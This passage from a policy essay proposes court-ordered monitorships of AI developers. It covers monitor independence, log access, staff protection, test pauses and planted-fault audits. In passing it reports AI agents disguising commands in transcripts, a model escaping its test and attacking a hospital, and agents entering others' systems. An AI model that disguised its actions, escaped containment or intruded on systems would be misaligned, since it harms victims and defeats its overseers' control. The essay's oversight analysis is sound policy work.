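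Finding independent monitors would be difficult. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators should hold no shares in the developer and should not depend on it financially. If read strictly, the Justice Department's bar on anyone who has recently worked for the company being monitored could also disqualify the most experienced candidates. METR, for example, has recent ties to four possible defendants, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models for the exercise described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

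The specimen order allows a monitor to have done past evaluation work if it was unpaid and the monitor published the results. It excludes any firm that earns substantial fees from the developer or from helping clients use the developer's models. The monitor can accept free computing power from the developer, which pays for the monitorship anyway, but the order fixes the amount in advance so that managers cannot use it to reward a friendly report or punish a critical one.

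### Access to models and records

The monitor can run any model within the order's scope, including unreleased ones and versions without safety filters. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. The specimen order allows both. It also requires the developer to preserve any model involved in a serious incident, with its test environment and training records, so that the monitor can reproduce what happened.

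The monitor searches the original logs directly, because someone who receives only selected transcripts cannot know what is missing. The logs must also be stored where the models cannot reach them. METR and Redwood Research estimated that an agent had disguised one command as another in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. The examples they found were small experiments and easy to spot, but a more capable model might disguise commands better.

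For the same reason, the monitor should not rely only on the developer's own models to read the logs. A second developer's model could check the analysis if it ran on the first developer's premises and sent no data out. People should also read a random sample of the logs in full.

### Protecting staff who talk to the monitor

Records seldom include the reasons people ignored a warning, so the monitor also needs frank interviews. A dispute at OpenAI shows how difficult these could be to get. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups in early October 2026.

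*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dismissals. Korbak said that OpenAI told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and a letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They feared that OpenAI's statements about their dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly.

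OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the researchers it dismissed had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not publish the details, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A developer has to be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, but colleagues who don't know the facts may decide it is safer to say nothing to an evaluator.

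The specimen order is meant to make clear what staff may share with the monitor. They can disclose anything within the order's scope and show the monitor any relevant document except confidential legal advice, and no company policy can make this a disciplinary offence. The order needs to be explicit because federal trade-secret law gives narrow protection. It covers people who report a suspected crime in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, and a technical evaluator is normally neither.

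The developer must also give the monitor ten working days' notice before dismissing anyone in the teams the order covers. The rule applies to everyone in those teams because, if it covered only employees who had spoken to the monitor, the developer would need to know who they were. If managers suspect an employee of leaking to anyone other than the monitor, they can cut off that employee's access immediately while the monitor investigates.

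### Keeping what the monitor sees secure

A monitor with access to unreleased models would be an obvious target for spies and criminals. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models, and that in May attackers probed its systems. It believes they obtained no sensitive information but called both incidents near misses.

Under the specimen order, the monitor's team works inside the developer's systems, on the developer's computers, and takes away only its own reports and notes. The developer's security staff could therefore see what the monitor was searching for and prepare managers for a surprise check. To prevent this, the order puts the records of the monitor's searches in a separate account. The developer can open them only if it has evidence of a security breach, and it must tell the judge if it does so.

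Team members also could not work for a rival developer for a year afterwards. This would protect trade secrets but deter some good candidates, so a longer ban would probably do more harm than good.

### Pausing a test or a release

A monitor who can only recommend and report may be too slow to stop a dangerous test, but giving the monitor a permanent veto would also be risky. A monitor who has approved a release has a reason to defend it later, and one person could hold up a very valuable product without answering to shareholders or voters.

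The specimen order instead lets the monitor pause a test or release for up to ten working days if the developer has not completed a safeguard that the order requires, such as an independent check that a test environment is sealed. The developer can ask the judge to lift the pause within 48 hours, and only the judge can extend it. The monitor cannot pause anything merely because they think the model is too powerful.

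The pause also applies to internal use, because a model can cause serious harm before any customer sees it. If the developer repeatedly misses its deadlines, the judge could limit the computing power it uses for training, much as regulators have limited the growth of banks.

American judges have no experience supervising AI tests, and some would be reluctant to delay a major product on the advice of one monitor. An independent technical adviser to the judge would help, but would have to come from the same small pool of experts as the monitor.

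### Measuring success

Incident counts, like counts of detected crimes, leave out whatever nobody detected, but the monitor can get around this by planting faults. If the monitor's team secretly opens 20 harmless gaps in test environments over a year and the developer's staff find 12, the monitor knows that they missed eight. The specimen order sets a target of 19 out of 20 by the final year and calls for a record of how long each discovery took.

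The monitor can use sampling to check whether the developer reports honestly on safety. If the monitor compares 60 randomly chosen reports with the original logs and finds no important errors, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one report in 20 contains one. They would need about 300 clean reports to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100. A developer may not produce that many, so the monitor should check every report that a release depends on.

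The monitor should also track how warnings move through the company, since OpenAI's staff failed to raise the alarm about what they saw in May. The specimen order requires a named manager to answer any warning about an escape within a day, and the monitor sends test warnings to check whether the manager does.

None of these measures proves that a new model is safe, because a developer could find every planted gap and still miss one that nobody had thought of.

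### What the public would learn

The monitor reports every six months and publishes a version of each report within 30 days. The developer can propose redactions to protect security or trade secrets, but the judge decides whether to allow them. The unredacted report goes to prosecutors and to the technical staff of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests advanced models.

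The specimen order copies a useful rule from METR's agreements, which lets evaluators disclose that a company has redacted something and whether an important conclusion depended on the redacted material. The monitor would also publish how many planted gaps the developer found, how many recommendations it accepted and how often the monitor paused a test. Competitors would learn little from these figures, and researchers could use them to compare cases.

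### Three years and models that last months

METR estimated that Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast as before. At that pace, a three-year monitorship would cover about six years of progress at the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not be surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times, which would put the range at about four to nine years. The estimate covers one company and relies mainly on benchmark scores, but any order focused on a particular model would soon be out of date.

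On the ordinary timetable, choosing a monitor and completing the first review could easily take seven months. If the developer replaces its main model every four months, the model that attacked the hospital could be two generations out of date by the time the monitor finishes reporting on it.

The specimen order applies to any model the developer trains while the order is in force. An interim expert starts within ten days of the plea and makes sure the developer preserves the evidence. Every six months, the monitor proposes changes to the technical requirements and the judge approves them, so the developer does not have to keep using a method of isolating models that has stopped working.

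The monitor's term is still three years, because the monitor needs to see whether good practice lasts under new managers and commercial pressure. The judge can end the term after two years if the developer has met its targets on two successive generations of models, or extend it up to the five-year limit on probation if the developer has not. Oversight beyond five years would need a permanent regulator.

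### Guidance and promises that already exist

A monitor could start with the questions about AI that the Justice Department added in September 2024 to its *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, which prosecutors use when deciding on charges, penalties and monitors. Under this guidance, prosecutors should ask whether a company has assessed the risks of the AI it uses, limits the AI to its intended purposes, tests that it works as intended and holds people accountable for its use. They should also ask what standard of human decision-making the company compares the AI with.

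Under the guidance, prosecutors should also consider whether a company spends far more on technology for making money than on technology for detecting and reducing risk. At an AI developer, they could compare the computing power and staff used for training with those used for safety testing.

The guidance was mainly meant for companies that use AI in ordinary business, such as a bank that screens payments with it. It does not cover how to isolate a model during a hacking test or when an unreleased model is too dangerous to run. It is also a list of questions, so a company does not break the law by giving poor answers.

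Developers have made more specific promises, but these are hard to enforce. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a nonbinding agreement of 2026, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic. The pledge can be interpreted in many ways. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November and presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. He considers the assessors good choices and the claim plausible, but argues that they have less access than Sam Altman promised on 12 September, when Altman pledged to match Anthropic's plan to give evaluators the access of an employee.

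Even a developer that wants to keep its promise has no agreed standard to follow. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. A developer could reduce an evaluator's access under the accord without breaking any law, though a regulator might accuse it of deceiving customers if it kept advertising the audits. If a court had ordered the access, the developer could be resentenced for reducing it.

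### Supervision without a prosecution

Civil and regulatory cases can lead to similar supervision without proof of a crime. The best route depends on whom the developer harmed and whether the model was for sale.

**State consumer-protection suits** are useful when a developer has misled the public about a product. Florida has proposed halting OpenAI's development of new models, which would be much more drastic than a monitorship. States can also settle with several companies at once. Under an opioid settlement that took effect in 2022, three large drug distributors accepted a monitor and agreed to pool data on suspicious orders. A similar settlement could require AI developers to share warnings about dangerous behaviour. But consumer law is poorly suited to cases where an unreleased model harms a company that was never a customer.

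Orders from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) often last 20 years and require regular reviews by an outside assessor. Facebook's experience shows how such reviews can fail. A 2012 order required the company to hire an assessor for its privacy programme. The assessor, the accounting firm PwC, found Facebook's controls effective in the two years to February 2017. The public later learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. In 2019 the FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty and a stricter order, which requires the FTC to approve the assessor and bars the assessor from relying mainly on what managers say.

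The FTC can also make a company destroy a model, as it did in 2021 with Everalbum, a photo app that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition without proper consent. But the agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair practice, only for breaking an order or a specific rule. It can also reverse its own orders. In December 2025 it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, partly because it thought the order burdened innovation.

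Private suits do not depend on government officials. If the California suit over OpenAI's agents entering other people's systems succeeds, the judge could appoint someone to check that the company obeys the court's order. But private plaintiffs may struggle to show that they have a right to sue, and many cases end in a payment with no reform.

**The EU's AI Act** gives officials the strongest powers of the four. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and obtain access to it, including its source code. It can make a developer reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability on the European market, or withdraw it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €50 billion,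 that is €1.5 billion, compared with a maximum of $40 million in the earlier American example of a false test result.

The Act's weakness is its exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A developer could argue that the exemption covers a hacking test of an unreleased model, even if the model attacks someone in Europe. The Commission would have a better case if the developer also sold a version of the model in Europe.

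### What a criminal case adds

Prosecutors can use search warrants and a grand jury, a panel that can order people to testify and hand over documents. These powers let them obtain private messages before the company decides what to publish. They can also threaten managers with prison, which may persuade a junior employee to explain who ignored a warning. If the company pleads guilty, it makes an admission that it cannot later dismiss as an opponent's allegation.

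Because grand-jury evidence is secret, prosecutors usually need a judge's permission to share it with civil regulators. If each agency waits for the others, a dangerous practice may continue for years. Civil regulators should therefore start their own inquiries early, as the car-safety regulator did in the Cruise case.

A prosecution makes the most sense when someone has lied or destroyed evidence, because other authorities then cannot trust what the company tells them. If a developer has been careless but honest, a regulator could order the same technical reforms sooner, without having to find a guilty employee.

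### Objections

#### Too few qualified monitors

One ten-person monitorship might be feasible, but three at once could exhaust the supply of independent experts. Developers pay skilled researchers far more than most evaluators can, and many of the people who understand these systems best hold shares in a developer.

New funding should gradually increase the supply of independent evaluators. Anthropic says that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up independent evaluation. But Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, so some of the new evaluators may have their own conflicts of interest. For much of the work, a monitor could bring in security engineers and accident investigators from other industries, since checking whether a network is isolated does not require knowing how to train a model. For the next few years, prosecutors should probably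 reserve monitors for the worst cases.

#### Selective or political prosecution

Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed incidents that resembled OpenAI's. If prosecutors charged only one of the four, people would suspect a political motive, especially if that company had quarrelled with the government. The law gives defendants little protection against selective prosecution. Under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), a company must produce some evidence that prosecutors spared others in a similar position before it can even obtain the government's files. The government could also use a monitor inside a developer to press it on unrelated matters, such as what its chatbot tells voters.

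A narrow scope and a supervising judge would limit this abuse, and charging companies only when there is evidence of lying would give prosecutors less freedom to pick a target. But these measures take effect only after the government has chosen whom to investigate, and an official can do a lot of damage with an investigation alone. This risk is a good reason to prefer a regulator that inspects every large developer in the same way.

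#### Protecting nationally important companies

Officials may hesitate to burden a company with a monitor if it supplies the armed forces or competes with Chinese developers. British officials made a similar argument in HSBC's favor in 2012. There is some evidence that monitors make companies less competitive, since Gallo and colleagues found a lasting fall in patents at monitored companies.

The specimen order would leave most of the developer's research alone, and a ten-day pause is unlikely to decide an international race. For secret government work, the monitor's team could include people with security clearance. A company that can't keep its models from escaping is also poorly placed to protect national security. The objection about competition and security is stronger against a long ban on training, which a judge should order only if milder measures have failed.

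#### Less disclosure

OpenAI let investigators into its offices and published a great deal that it had no clear duty to reveal. If prosecutors used such reports to obtain a conviction, lawyers for other developers might advise their clients to keep quiet. That would be a serious problem as long as the public depends on voluntary disclosure.

A duty to report would reduce the problem, and prosecutors could promise not to charge a developer over an honest and prompt report, except in extreme cases. Another model is aviation, where the National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence after a crash, but US law bars people suing for damages from using its reports in court. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the investigators' post on the forum LessWrong, wanted AI developers to give investigators the same access the board has, by law if necessary.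 A permanent body of this kind could find out what went wrong after every serious incident and leave prosecutors to deal with the companies that lied to it.

#### Acting too late

A monitor starts work only after a crime, probably a year or more later. That delay is tolerable if the harm was a stolen database, but a monitor is no help if a model has contributed to a disaster that killed thousands of people, or if someone has stolen and copied a dangerous model's weights.

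Supporters can reply that one conviction may frighten other developers into improving their tests, and that prosecutors could act before anyone is hurt if a developer lies about a near miss. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on a developer making a detectable mistake that is serious enough to prosecute without being catastrophic. For irreversible harms, governments would need to carry out inspections and impose binding safety requirements before the test begins.
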